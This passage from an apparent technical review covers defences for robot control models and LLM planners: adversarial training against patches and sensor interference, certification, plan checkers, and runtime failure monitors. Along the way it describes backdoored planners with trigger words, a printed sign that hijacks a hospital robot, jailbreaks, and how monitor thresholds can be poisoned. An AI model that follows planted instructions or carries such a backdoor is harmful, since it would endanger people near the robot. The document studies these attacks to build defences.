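The defence works best against random noise. A square of noise reduced the original policy's performance by about 21 percentage points, and the retrained encoder almost eliminated that loss. This is useful even if nobody attacks the robot, because kitchens contain many patterned objects unrelated to the task.

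The defense helps considerably against real attacks, but the robot remains easy to sabotage. The defended policy still fails about two times in three when an EDPA patch is in view. It does worst on long tasks, only partly because they are harder. Under EDPA, it kept about three quarters of its clean success rate on Spatial but only about a sixth on Long.

The average loss on clean images is about 1.5 percentage points. This includes a loss of 5.3 points on Object and a gain of 4.1 on Goal, so an owner whose tasks resemble the Object suite would see a larger loss than the average.

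Xu and colleagues also name a weakness in the method. A patch pasted at an arbitrary place sometimes hides an important object, such as the bowl the robot should pick up. The loss still trains the encoder to reproduce the vectors of the clean image, in which the bowl is visible. This may train the encoder to represent objects without visual evidence of them.

### Training on interference with cameras

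An attacker can also interfere directly with a robot's sensors. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) simulated six kinds of interference with cameras and two with microphones. Lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound can blind a camera or leave its picture striped, cut up or blurred. The microphone attacks either drown out the spoken instruction or add a false one.

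Their defence is simpler than the encoder training. They first trained each policy on clean data, then continued with a mixture in which 30 per cent of the data contained simulated interference. The software picked one of the six camera attacks and its strength at random. It did not search for the most harmful interference, so the method has no inner maximisation and is closer to ordinary data augmentation.

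The tests used the same six camera attacks at medium strength. The table shows the paper's success rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The last two columns are also averaged over the six attacks.

| Policy | Clean, before training | Clean, after training | Attacked, before training | Attacked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 73.7 | 27.7 | 50.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
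| π0 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

OpenVLA gained most from adversarial training because it had the most room to improve. Its success rate under ultrasound blur rose from almost zero to 44.4 per cent, but under projected light it hardly changed, from 42.5 to 45.2 per cent. The other three policies use more than one camera and performed fairly well under attack even without adversarial training. Success without an attack fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points across the four policies, but π0 lost 7.8 points on the Long suite.

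These figures come from simulation, and results in the same paper give reason to doubt that they carry over to real robots. On a real Franka arm, undefended π0 completed a simple block task in 10 of 10 attempts without interference, but in only 11 of 60 under the six camera attacks. In simulation, π0 still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time under the strong setting. The real interference was evidently much more damaging than the simulated interference, and the team did not test the defended policies on the real arm.

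The training included no microphone attacks, and there is no reason to expect training on camera attacks to help against them. A policy that never receives its instruction has to guess the task from the scene. On the Goal suite, where the same scene is used with many instructions, undefended π0 succeeded in only 4.6 per cent of runs without an instruction.

### Training on disturbed actions

Of the three defences, RobustVLA covers the widest range of disturbances but the fewest deliberate attacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested policies under 17 disturbances to images, instructions, actions and surroundings, and found that the policies were most vulnerable to disturbances in actions. Action noise equal to 2.5 per cent of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52.4 per cent, and noise of 5 per cent made the policy fail completely.

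The inner step therefore attacks the demonstrated action, changing it from A to A + δ. Because π0, like SmolVLA, trains on mixtures of demonstrated actions and noise, this changes both the mixture and the correct answer. The defence searches in three small steps for the δ that raises the squared error most, with no component of δ larger than 0.03. Training then lowers both this error and the ordinary one. According to the paper, this discourages the policy from being overconfident about one exact movement and gives extra weight to examples it fits badly.

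The defence also trains the policy to give the same action when an image or instruction changes in ways that don't affect the task. At each step, the software chooses a kind of disturbance, favouring those that have recently raised the error most and giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It also searches for the worst pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels.

For π0, average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6 to 76.6 per cent, while success without disturbances fell from 96.0 to 95.5 per cent. The gains varied widely between disturbances. With a tenth of the camera's pixels dead, success rose from 20.8 to 93.8 per cent, but when something pushed the arm, a disturbance not used in training, it rose only from 37.1 to 40.8 per cent. For OpenVLA, average success under the disturbances rose from 34.4 to 47.6 per cent.

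A policy trained on randomly chosen input disturbances, without the action training, averaged 61.8 per cent, slightly worse than π0 with no extra training. This suggests that simply adding more kinds of altered data can be a poor use of training time, although random choice clearly worked better in *Phantom Menace*, where the tests repeated the kinds of interference used in training.

Judging by the paper's pseudocode, RobustVLA needs at least seven passes through the model for each training update, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning. A more thorough inner search would take even more memory and time, according to the paper. Once trained, the policy runs as fast as it did before this training.

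This is the only one of the three defences that its developers tested on a real arm. They used a Fairino FR5 with four household tasks, 25 demonstrations for each, and disturbances such as added lighting, stray objects, miscalibrated motors and speech in dialect. On one task, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5 per cent of disturbed trials and π0 in 37.5 per cent. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95 and 65 per cent. More demonstrations help, but in this test they did not replace adversarial training.

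None of the 17 disturbances was an adversarial patch. The "adversarial prompts" among them contained typing errors and irrelevant words, which the developers added as distractions without optimising them against the policy. A good score on these tests shows that the policy tolerates a messy room and a noisy motor, but gives little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who searches for its weak points.

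### How far the protection extends

The encoder defence also works against some patches it was not trained on. Success rose by 36 points under UPA and 19 points under UADA, although neither was used in training. This may be because the attacks exploit the same weakness. Xu and colleagues noticed that all three kinds of patch looked somewhat like a robot arm. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that patches from several attacks all distort the policy's perception of its own arm.

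A harder test would use patches designed to exploit this weakness. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made patches that suppress the encoder's response to the real arm and imitate an arm somewhere else. They built one patch using a single public model and recordings of real robots, then tried it on 12 policies in simulation. The failure rate averaged 63.7 per cent and exceeded 99 per cent for all four versions of OpenVLA. None of the 12 policies had undergone adversarial training, so the result doesn't show that the encoder defence would fail. An obvious next test is to try such patches on OpenVLA with the retrained encoder.

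The encoder defence is largely untested against changes in viewpoint. It trains on flat squares pasted into the picture from one fixed camera. A printed patch on a kitchen table appears tilted, catches the light and may be partly covered by the arm. From a camera on the wrist, it also changes shape and size as the gripper moves. Xu and colleagues attacked policies that use two cameras, but they had to give each camera a separate patch because they couldn't compute how one patch would look from both. They did not test the defence on those policies or against patches of other sizes, although larger patches did more harm to undefended policies.

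Physical tests of attacks have limits too. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) used a printed patch 18 centimetres across, but mounted it on a rigid support roughly facing the camera. It also found that compressing or blurring the images gave little protection, so an owner can't replace adversarial training with a simple image filter.

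The most important missing test is an adaptive attack. Xu and colleagues don't state whether they optimized their test patches against the original encoder or the retrained one. If they used the original, the table shows how the defence performs against an attacker who doesn't know about it. A fair test would search for new patches against the defended policy, with more steps and more random restarts than the training used.

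An attacker may be able to run that search, because if many owners download the same defended encoder from a public site, the attacker can too. Fine-tuning the policy afterwards gives only limited protection. In Xu and colleagues' tests, patches made using only the public base model still cut the success rate of undefended, fine-tuned OpenVLA policies to about 25 per cent.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on a defence that needs no retraining. Their software uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compares this with the position indicated by the encoder's vectors. A patch that creates a phantom arm makes the two positions differ. The team then attacked their own detector with patches designed either to preserve the encoder's representation of the real arm or to minimise the mismatch directly. Both kinds of patch were less effective at disrupting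 the robot. The method depends on untampered joint readings and a calibrated camera, so an attacker who controlled the arm's computer could defeat it.

A defence that leaves the policy's weights unchanged can still reduce success on clean tasks. Horiba and colleagues looked for an internal signal that rises when a patch is present, and suppressed it whenever a small detector raised an alarm. With ten patch appearances in each run, the defence raised SmolVLA's success only from 6.2 to 7.6 per cent, and it lowered clean success from 41.4 to 36.6 per cent, which would make it a poor choice for the kitchen arm.

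### What a certificate adds

Tests of adversarial training show only how a policy performed against the attacks tried. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for patches and painted textures that fit inside a square of a fixed maximum size in each camera image.

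CertVLA hides parts of the image with a fixed set of square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers any adversarial patch within the size limit. Which mask covers the patch is unknown, so CertVLA applies a mask i to the image and predicts a sequence of actions, Aᵢ. It then adds each mask j in turn and predicts again, giving Aᵢⱼ. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so one of these predictions is exactly what the policy would have produced without the patch. If all of them are close to Aᵢ, then that one is too, and the arm can carry out Aᵢ.

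For an image classifier, "close" can simply mean the same label. Robot actions are continuous numbers that almost never match exactly, so CertVLA needs a tolerance. It divides the distance between Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢ by a typical distance for that pair of masks on clean runs, which gives a score zᵢⱼ. The score for a whole run is

R = max over predictions of [ min over i of ( max over j of zᵢⱼ ) ].

For each prediction, the formula finds the first mask that minimizes the worst-case disagreement. R is the largest of these values across the run, and the run is certified if R stays below a threshold set from clean runs.

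In simulation with patches in view, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94 per cent of its tasks, and all of those successful runs were certified. π0 completed 83.5 per cent, but only 61.8 per cent of all its runs were both successful and certified. On a real arm, π0.5, a later version of π0, completed nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. CertVLA raised the number completed with a patch to six, three of which were certified. Ten trials are too few to measure the improvement well, but the drop from the simulated results is large.

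With the threshold used for these results, up to half of clean runs can go uncertified. If the kitchen arm stopped whenever a prediction failed the check, it might stop during half its tasks with no attacker present. CertVLA instead lets the arm continue with an uncertified action, but the proof then no longer covers the run. A looser threshold would certify more runs but let the actions differ more from those the policy would choose without the patch.

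Computing time is another obstacle. One of the paper's settings uses an 8-by-8 grid of mask positions. Even if the first mask passes, the software needs 65 predictions, one with that mask alone and 64 with a second mask added. At SmolVLA's 99 milliseconds per prediction, running them one after another would take over six seconds for 1.7 seconds of movement. Trying every pair would take 4,160 predictions and almost seven minutes. A graphics card can process several predictions at once, but an owner with only a laptop could not realistically use this check.

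Long tasks are even harder to certify, because one failed check voids the certificate for the whole run. A 30-second task on the kitchen arm takes about 18 predictions. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing, only about 40 per cent of runs would pass every check.

Each action also changes what the robot sees next, so an arm that moves slightly wrong has to continue from the wrong place, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can still get the next one right. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes how early errors accumulate until long tasks fail. Guo, Wu and colleagues cite theory in which the accumulated error of a policy trained on fixed recordings can grow with the square of the task's length. Tolerating a small error at each step can therefore lead to a large one by the end of the task.

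CertVLA compares each action with the one the policy would take from the arm's current position if the patch weren't there, rather than comparing the arm's whole path with the one it would have followed without an attack. The certificate therefore guarantees that each action is reasonable, but it guarantees that the arm will finish the task only if a series of such actions always leads to success. The owner of a kitchen arm has no practical way to establish that in advance. The guarantee also doesn't cover patches larger than the size limit.

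## Checking a robot's plan before it moves

Many robots use a language model as a task planner, which turns a request such as "cut the apple" into a list of steps for other software to carry out. Because the list is text, another program can check it before the robot moves. This check can take seconds instead of the 33 milliseconds available for a motor command. Like other late checks, it can catch a bad plan regardless of the cause.

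*MuTRAP* (2025) describes how a team at Binghamton University trained a robot's planner on poisoned examples. When a trigger word appeared in the instruction, the planner directed a real robot arm to cut a toy hand instead of an apple. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a member of the team, points out in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies use models trained by third parties, so the companies may never see the poisoned examples. The team also built a defence, PROTEA, and presented both the attack and the defence at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, according to DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026).

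### How PROTEA follows objects through a plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a safety judge. The judge needs the plan and a description of the room that lists each object's state (open, dirty, switched on) and position relative to other objects. The defence also assumes that the attacker hasn't tampered with the judge.

Simply giving all this to a language model can fail because a room contains many objects, most of them irrelevant, and because the harmful steps may be far apart. Altaweel and colleagues give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with ordinary chores in between. None of these steps looks alarming unless the model also has a record of what is in the cup.

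PROTEA therefore first removes the objects that the plan doesn't involve and stores the rest of the description in a memory. It then checks the plan one step at a time. For each step, the judge receives the step, a list of the actions the robot can perform, the current memory, and the previous steps. It outputs "malicious" or "not malicious", with a one-line reason if the output is "malicious". When a step passes, a second call to a language model predicts how the step will change the room, and PROTEA updates the memory. When a step fails, the robot halts and the planner writes a new plan under extra constraints.

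The project page for *PROTEA* shows what the memory is for with a 23-step plan for making toast. At step 7 the robot puts paper in a frying pan. It spends the next 11 steps fetching bread and toasting it. It then returns to the pan, puts it on the stove and, at step 23, switches the stove on. Switching on a stove under a pan is normal in cooking, but the memory should show that this pan has paper in it.

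### What PROTEA caught and what it stopped by mistake

Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a test set of 1,438 plans, from household plans for the VirtualHome simulator. They started with 750 harmless plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours covering fire, electrical hazards, damage to property, harm to animals, loss of valuables, and poisoning. They then inserted these behaviours into harmless plans. In easy cases, the harmful steps stay together at the beginning or end. In medium cases, two to four harmless steps separate them, and in hard cases, five or more.

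The team tried six language models as judges and compared PROTEA with two simpler versions. One gives the judge the whole plan and the whole room at once. The other also gives it the whole plan at once, but first removes irrelevant objects from the room.

The paper reports recall, which is the share of harmful plans that the judge detected, and precision, which is the share of its alarms that were correct. An owner also needs to know how often the judge stops a harmless plan. That rate is

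false-alarm rate = recall × (harmful plans / harmless plans) × (1 − precision) / precision.

The estimates in the table assume that the set contains all 750 harmless plans and that the other 688 plans are harmful. The delay is an average over 18 plans. All other figures are percentages.

| Judge | Detected, whole plan at once | Detected, PROTEA | False alarms, whole plan at once (estimate) | False alarms, PROTEA (estimate) | PROTEA's delay per plan |
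|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 92.4 | 9 | 20 | 25 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 3 | 26 | 72 seconds |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 94.6 | 7 | 39 | 204 seconds |

With these three judges, PROTEA detected about as many harmful plans as the simplest version but raised far more false alarms. Altaweel and colleagues attribute the false alarms to overthinking. When the judge assessed one step at a time, it flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, throwing away clean towels or turning on a second lamp. If a household robot ran ten harmless plans a day with GPT-4o-mini as its judge, PROTEA would stop about two of them, and the simplest version would stop about one.

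PROTEA did much better with the other three models. Given the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 detected 78.7 per cent of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. All three did worse when the harmful steps were further apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised detection by up to about 30 per cent on medium and hard plans, and the full step-by-step method usually raised it further. It also helped with valuables such as keys and wallets, the category the judges found hardest.

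PROTEA makes more than 20 calls to a language model for a typical plan, while the simplest version makes one. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model may need less help with long plans. A team choosing a defence should therefore test its own judge with both versions before adopting the slower one.

The object filter is worth having if a team uses the step-by-step approach. Without it, GPT-4o-mini took 52 seconds per plan instead of 25 and processed nearly seven times as much text.

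Some important tests are missing. The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves, partly with the help of a language model, so HarmPlan doesn't include plans from a backdoored planner or from an attacker who has practised against PROTEA. None of its six categories is injury to a person. The HarmPlan results don't show whether PROTEA would catch the toy-hand plan, though it should be easy to catch because its last step names the hand. In the paper's robot demonstration, an arm throws away a box with medicine inside, which shows that a robot can carry out the harmful plan but not that PROTEA can stop it.

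### Safety rules in temporal logic

PROTEA's judge relies on what it learned about harm in training rather than on a list of forbidden acts, and it may give a different answer to the same question. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues described in 2025, starts from general safety rules that people write in advance.

George Pappas, one of RoboGuard's developers, points out in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto a hand is not. RoboGuard therefore has a trusted language model read the rules and a description of the robot's surroundings, reason through them step by step, and write constraints for that scene.

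It writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. A conventional algorithm that doesn't use a language model then checks the plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the algorithm builds a new plan that satisfies them all and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted.

Take the rule "never move the blade while a hand is in the cutting area". Let b mean that the blade is moving, and h that a hand is in the area. The rule becomes

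G ¬(b ∧ h),

where G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the planner proposes these four steps.

| Step | Blade moving (b) | Hand in area (h) | Rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the knife from the rack | yes | no | yes |
| 2. Wait while the user puts an apple on the board and holds it | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Cut the apple | yes | yes | **no** |
| 4. Return the knife to the rack | yes | no | yes |

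Step 3 makes both b and h true, so the checker rejects the plan before the robot touches the knife. One fix could be to add a step between steps 2 and 3 in which the robot asks the user to let go and keeps the blade still until the user's hand has moved away.

A robot that never moves also obeys this rule, so the repair needs a goal as well. With c for "the apple is cut" and F for "at some step", the robot needs a plan that satisfies

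G ¬(b ∧ h) ∧ F c.

If the user insists on holding the apple throughout, no plan can satisfy both the request and the safety constraint, so RoboGuard keeps the constraint and drops the request.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* that RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from over 90 per cent to under 2.5 per cent. RoboGuard's developers found no loss of performance on safe plans.

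These results look better than those of PROTEA, which let through 5 to 14 per cent of harmful plans with its three stronger judges, but the tests are too different to rank the two defences. A jailbreak typically gets the planner to do something openly dangerous, whereas the harmful plans in HarmPlan have a few bad steps hidden among good ones. Altaweel and colleagues didn't test RoboGuard on HarmPlan. They argue that rule-based methods depend on carefully written rules and expert knowledge, which are often unavailable and rarely carry over to new settings. That objection is strong for a family kitchen but weaker for a factory cell with a few known hazards.

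The algorithm checks the plan exactly, but only against the formula it receives. If the language model left the G out of the blade rule, the formula would apply only to the first step, where no hand is present, and the four-step plan would pass. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Safety Chip, that also turns ordinary language into temporal logic and lets people verify the constraints. Human verification is practical for a dozen permanent rules, but much less so for constraints that a model rewrites every time the room changes.

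### Comparing commands with instructions

A plan can be harmless and still not be what the user asked for. PROTEA's step-by-step judge is unlikely to detect this, because the prompt on the project page doesn't include the user's request. When a robot throws a wallet in the bin, the judge has no information about whether the owner asked it to. The missing request may also explain some of the false alarms about clean towels.

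Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, tested a checker that does receive the user's request. Gong and colleagues list this kind of checker, a second language model, under supply-chain verification. The tests used a simulated robot and a small real robot car, both running ROS 2. One language model turned the request into a speed, a turning rate and a duration. A second model, Llama-3-8B, compared the proposed command with the request and blocked the command if the two didn't match.

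The researchers put backdoors into four language models so that a trigger phrase made the car turn left whatever the user wanted. The checker cut the attack's average success rate in triggered tests from 83 per cent to about 20 per cent. Performance on ordinary instructions stayed close to its earlier level of more than 93 per cent.

With the checker, the car took between eight and nine seconds to start moving after an instruction, up from less than one second. In the paper's sample commands, the car drives for one second at a time. If each command had to wait for approval, the car would stand still for about nine tenths of the journey. A smaller checker might be faster, but models with about three billion parameters gave inconsistent verdicts. It makes more sense to run a check this slow once, on a complete plan.

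One attack in five still succeeded, even though the test was fairly easy. A left turn contradicts an instruction to drive forward, but many commands would be consistent with a request such as "tidy the kitchen", including some that an attacker might choose.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) checks the robot's actions against a signed list of permissions instead of using a second model. Before the robot starts, the operator signs a mission that specifies which robot may act, what it may do, with which objects, in which areas and until when. A program without a language model compares every proposed action with this mission. The action must also pass a separate safety check.

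In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to nurse station 101 when its camera picks up a printed notice that redirects all packages to station 103. The new route is safe, so a safety check could approve it. AuthGuard-R rejects it because text from a camera can't change a destination that the operator signed.

In 240 attack trials with two language models as planners, the planners followed the attacker's change 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary, and they haven't yet run AuthGuard-R in a robot simulator or with ROS 2. The program rejects any action outside the mission, and these attacks all involved such actions, so the perfect score is less surprising than it looks. The hard part is writing a mission that permits everything the job needs and little else. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge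 that a signature doesn't help if the signed permissions are too broad.

### When the description of the scene is wrong

PROTEA and RoboGuard both check a description of the room, which may not match the room. In the four-step plan, suppose the camera software misses the user's hand because a patch disrupts detection or a bowl blocks the view. Then h is false at step 3, the formula holds, and the robot cuts, injuring the user even though the logic worked correctly. AuthGuard-R has the same weakness, because it relies on the robot's estimate of which object it is holding and which room it is in.

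PROTEA's object filter creates a further risk because it keeps only the objects that the plan involves. A plan to cut an apple involves an apple, a knife and a board, so the filter could remove a hand resting on the board unless the board's description mentions it. In the toy-hand attack, the filter would keep the hand only because the plan names it. An attacker who could control the timing might leave the plan unchanged and wait for someone to reach across the board.

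PROTEA's memory can also stop matching the real scene, because it stores a model's prediction of each step's effect, not a new camera image. If the gripper drops the cup at step 4, the memory still shows the cup in the gripper at step 5. Updating the memory from the cameras after each movement would help, but the check would then depend on the cameras again.

### Missing rules and harmful combinations

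RoboGuard can enforce only constraints that follow from its general rules. If nobody wrote a rule about valuables, it won't block a plan to throw away the owner's keys. PROTEA's judge may flag such a plan without a rule, since language models have learned much common sense, but it missed some plans that threw away credit cards or dropped a glass on the floor.

PROTEA also missed some of the combinations of steps it was meant to catch, such as a plan that puts a spoon in a bowl, puts the bowl in a microwave, and switches the microwave on. Most of its misses happened because it failed to work out how objects were related or what would follow later. Fewer came from errors in updating its memory, so a longer memory alone would not fix most of the misses.

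Temporal logic handles combinations well once someone has thought of them. Let p mean that the robot pours bleach into the cup, s that it serves a drink in the cup, and w that it has washed the cup. The rule

G (p → (¬s W w))

means that after any bleach goes in, the robot may not serve from the cup unless it washes the cup first. The arrow means "if, then", and W means "unless and until". The rule works however many chores separate the bleach from the coffee, but it does nothing about weedkiller. A broader rule about poisonous liquids and drinking vessels would cover both, but then something has to recognise that an unlabelled bottle is poisonous.

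Harm split between two plans would be even harder to detect, because PROTEA starts each plan with an empty history. If the robot pours the bleach into the cup on Monday and serves the coffee on Tuesday, the second plan looks harmless unless the description of the room records what is in the cup.

### When the planner and the checker share a fault

Two judges that each miss 8 per cent of harmful plans would together miss about 0.6 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 8 per cent if they made the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues recommend separate models for planning and safety for this reason.

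A company that downloads its planner and checker from the same supplier may get the same backdoor in both. Xie and Wei-Kocsis didn't test this case, because only their planner loaded the add-on weights that contained the backdoors. Their checker also received the user's full instruction, including the trigger phrase, so a trigger or jailbreak written to affect both models could have reached both.

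PROTEA withholds the request from its step-by-step judge, so attack words in the request reach the judge only if the planner copies them into the plan. RoboGuard also keeps the user's input from the model that writes its constraints. Neither precaution helps if the attacker controls the description of the room, for example by placing a printed sign where the robot will read it.

The part of RoboGuard that applies the formula and AuthGuard-R's comparison with the signed mission have no learned weights, so a trigger word can't directly change their results. For the most serious hazards, a short list of fixed rules that people have read and tested therefore seems a better last check than another language model.

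### Robots without a readable plan

All these checks need steps, commands or named actions as input. Gong and colleagues point out that language models typically do only a robot's planning, while a VLA both plans and chooses actions. SmolVLA outputs motor positions with no labels such as "grab" or "knife", so PROTEA has no steps to judge. Likewise, b and h have no values until other software works out where the gripper will go.

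The owner could put a language-model planner above the VLA and check the short instructions that pass between them. This would catch dangerous instructions from the planner, but not faults in the VLA. "Put the brick in the box" is a harmless instruction, but a poisoned or malfunctioning VLA can respond to it with any movement the motors allow.

Software can also check the predicted positions with geometry. Huang and colleagues describe systems that calculate every state a robot could reach by taking an action, and reject the action if any of those states is unsafe. On the kitchen arm, such a check could keep the gripper within a fixed area of the table without any written plan. But it couldn't detect whether the arm was picking up the right brick, or protect a child whose position the software didn't know.

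## Detecting abnormal behaviour while a robot is working

A VLA like the one on the kitchen arm produces no plan for a checker to read, but a runtime monitor can watch other signals, such as the VLA's internal values, which change with every prediction, and the messages that programs on many robots constantly exchange. The monitor can learn what these signals normally look like and raise an alarm when they deviate from that pattern. It may detect attacks that nobody has anticipated, but its alarms are hard to interpret.

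### A failure score from inside the policy

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small detector that reads a VLA's internal values and estimates whether the current run will fail. The paper first plots these values for a policy called π0-FAST on long simulated tasks. When the policy was failing, the values gathered in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, they moved into that region only after the robot dropped a pot.

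At each prediction, the detector takes the values from the policy's last layer, just before they become actions, and combines them into one list of numbers, eₜ. One version of the detector passes each list through a small network g and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so this score can only rise. It should rise slowly in a good run and by nearly 1 at every step in a bad one. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again, for example if the robot recovers from a bad grasp.

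Both versions learn from recorded runs labelled "success" or "failure". Nobody has to mark when a run went wrong, because training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. Training usually takes less than a minute on a data-centre graphics card. In use, the detector adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

The developers held back some tasks from training to test the detector on tasks it had never seen. The table shows how well the version with the rising score separated failures from successes. The measure is the chance, in per cent, that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing would give 50.

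| Policy | Robot | Recorded runs | Tasks held back | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Simulated arm | 500 | 3 of 10 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST | Simulated arm | 500 | 3 of 10 | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0 | Simulated arm | 500 | 3 of 10 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0 (a reproduction) | Two simulated robots | 800 | 1 of 4 for each robot | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST | Real Franka arm | 780 | 3 of 13 | 86.8 | 64.2 |

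On new tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78.0, compared with 73.9 for the best other method, which measures how close the internal values are to those of stored successes and failures. On new tasks with the real arm, SAFE still did better than the other methods but would rank more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Its developers suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

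The result on familiar tasks is more encouraging for the kitchen arm, but to achieve it the owner would have to record failures as well as successes. The developers used 30 of each for every real task, and they didn't test SAFE on SmolVLA.

To measure how early the alarms came, a person watched videos of the failed runs and marked when someone should have stepped in. With π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE could raise the alarm before that moment. With π0-FAST, it predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector is probably recognising scenes in which the policy tends to fail. Such a warning is useful, but a detector that works this way could miss an attack that begins halfway through an easy task. The human marks were also rather late in some cases, such as when a robot froze and the person marked the failure a few seconds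 afterwards.

The simulated tests used LIBERO, which ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed runs therefore last longer, and a detector that only measured elapsed time would appear perfect. To remove this bias, the developers compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

The alarm goes off when a score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set that threshold using only successful runs. Suppose the kitchen arm's owner records 99 successful runs that weren't used to train the detector, and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest of those 99 scores.

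To see why, add one new normal run. If it is no different from the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, for n successful runs and a target α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

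With fewer than 19 runs and a 5 per cent target, k is larger than n, so the method can't give a threshold. Collecting 99 successes would take about 110 attempts at SmolVLA's 90 per cent success rate on familiar bricks, or just under an hour at 30 seconds per attempt.

The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the owner might have recorded. The threshold from any one set will usually give a false-alarm rate between about 2 and 9 per cent.

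*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run. This matters for the rising score, which is always highest at the end. A fixed threshold would have to be above the final score of a normal run, so if a run failed in the first few seconds, its score would take a long time to reach the threshold. The moving threshold is the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. The margin is also calculated from the successful runs, and is chosen so that a new successful run should stay below the threshold from start to finish with the chosen probability.

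All of this assumes that new normal runs resemble the old ones. SAFE deliberately broke this assumption by setting thresholds on familiar tasks and testing them on new ones. In three of the five settings, the detector raised more false alarms than the target allowed. A new lamp or tablecloth might also cause extra false alarms on the kitchen arm. Changing the policy is a problem too, because its internal values change with it. SAFE needed separate detectors for two versions of π0 for this reason, so an owner who fine-tunes the policy again should expect to retrain the detector and record new runs.

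The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calculation includes no attacked runs, so it does not show how many attacks the detector will miss. A detector that produced random scores would also meet the 5 per cent target while missing 95 per cent of attacks.

An attacker who can tamper with the recorded runs can also raise the threshold. If five of the 99 runs were attacked and had very high scores, the threshold (the 95th smallest score) would be the lowest of those five, and later attacks of the same kind could go undetected.

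### Why most alarms are not attacks

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers interfere with 10 runs out of 10,000, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal runs. It produces

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms
- 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 false alarms.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. Conformal prediction would then need more than 1,100 successful runs to set the threshold.

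This example treats every run without an attack as normal, but robots also fail by accident. If one unattacked run in ten fails this way and the detector catches 90 per cent of those failures too, it will raise about 899 alarms for accidents, 450 false alarms and the same 9 alarms for attacks. About two alarms in three then come from a run that is going wrong, but fewer than one in a hundred come from an attack. The owner can reasonably let such an alarm pause the arm, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of tampering.

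### Reading safety concepts

A detector can also look for signs of danger rather than failure. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for dangerous concepts, such as gasoline or a knife, in a policy's internal values. The method is separate from SAFE, despite the similar name, and doesn't learn from failed runs.

The team had a vision-language model list the objects in the robot's training scenes and instructions. A language model then wrote short instructions about each object, such as carrying a gasoline can to the garage. The team ran these instructions and images through the policy and recorded the values in its last decoder layer. For each object, they found the direction uᵢ in which these values varied most. The language model also gave each object a harm weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with a higher weight for a knife than for a bowl.

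While the robot works, the software approximates the policy's current values h as a mixture of a few concepts:

h ≈ z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_M u_M.

The size of zᵢ shows how strongly concept i is present, and the danger score is

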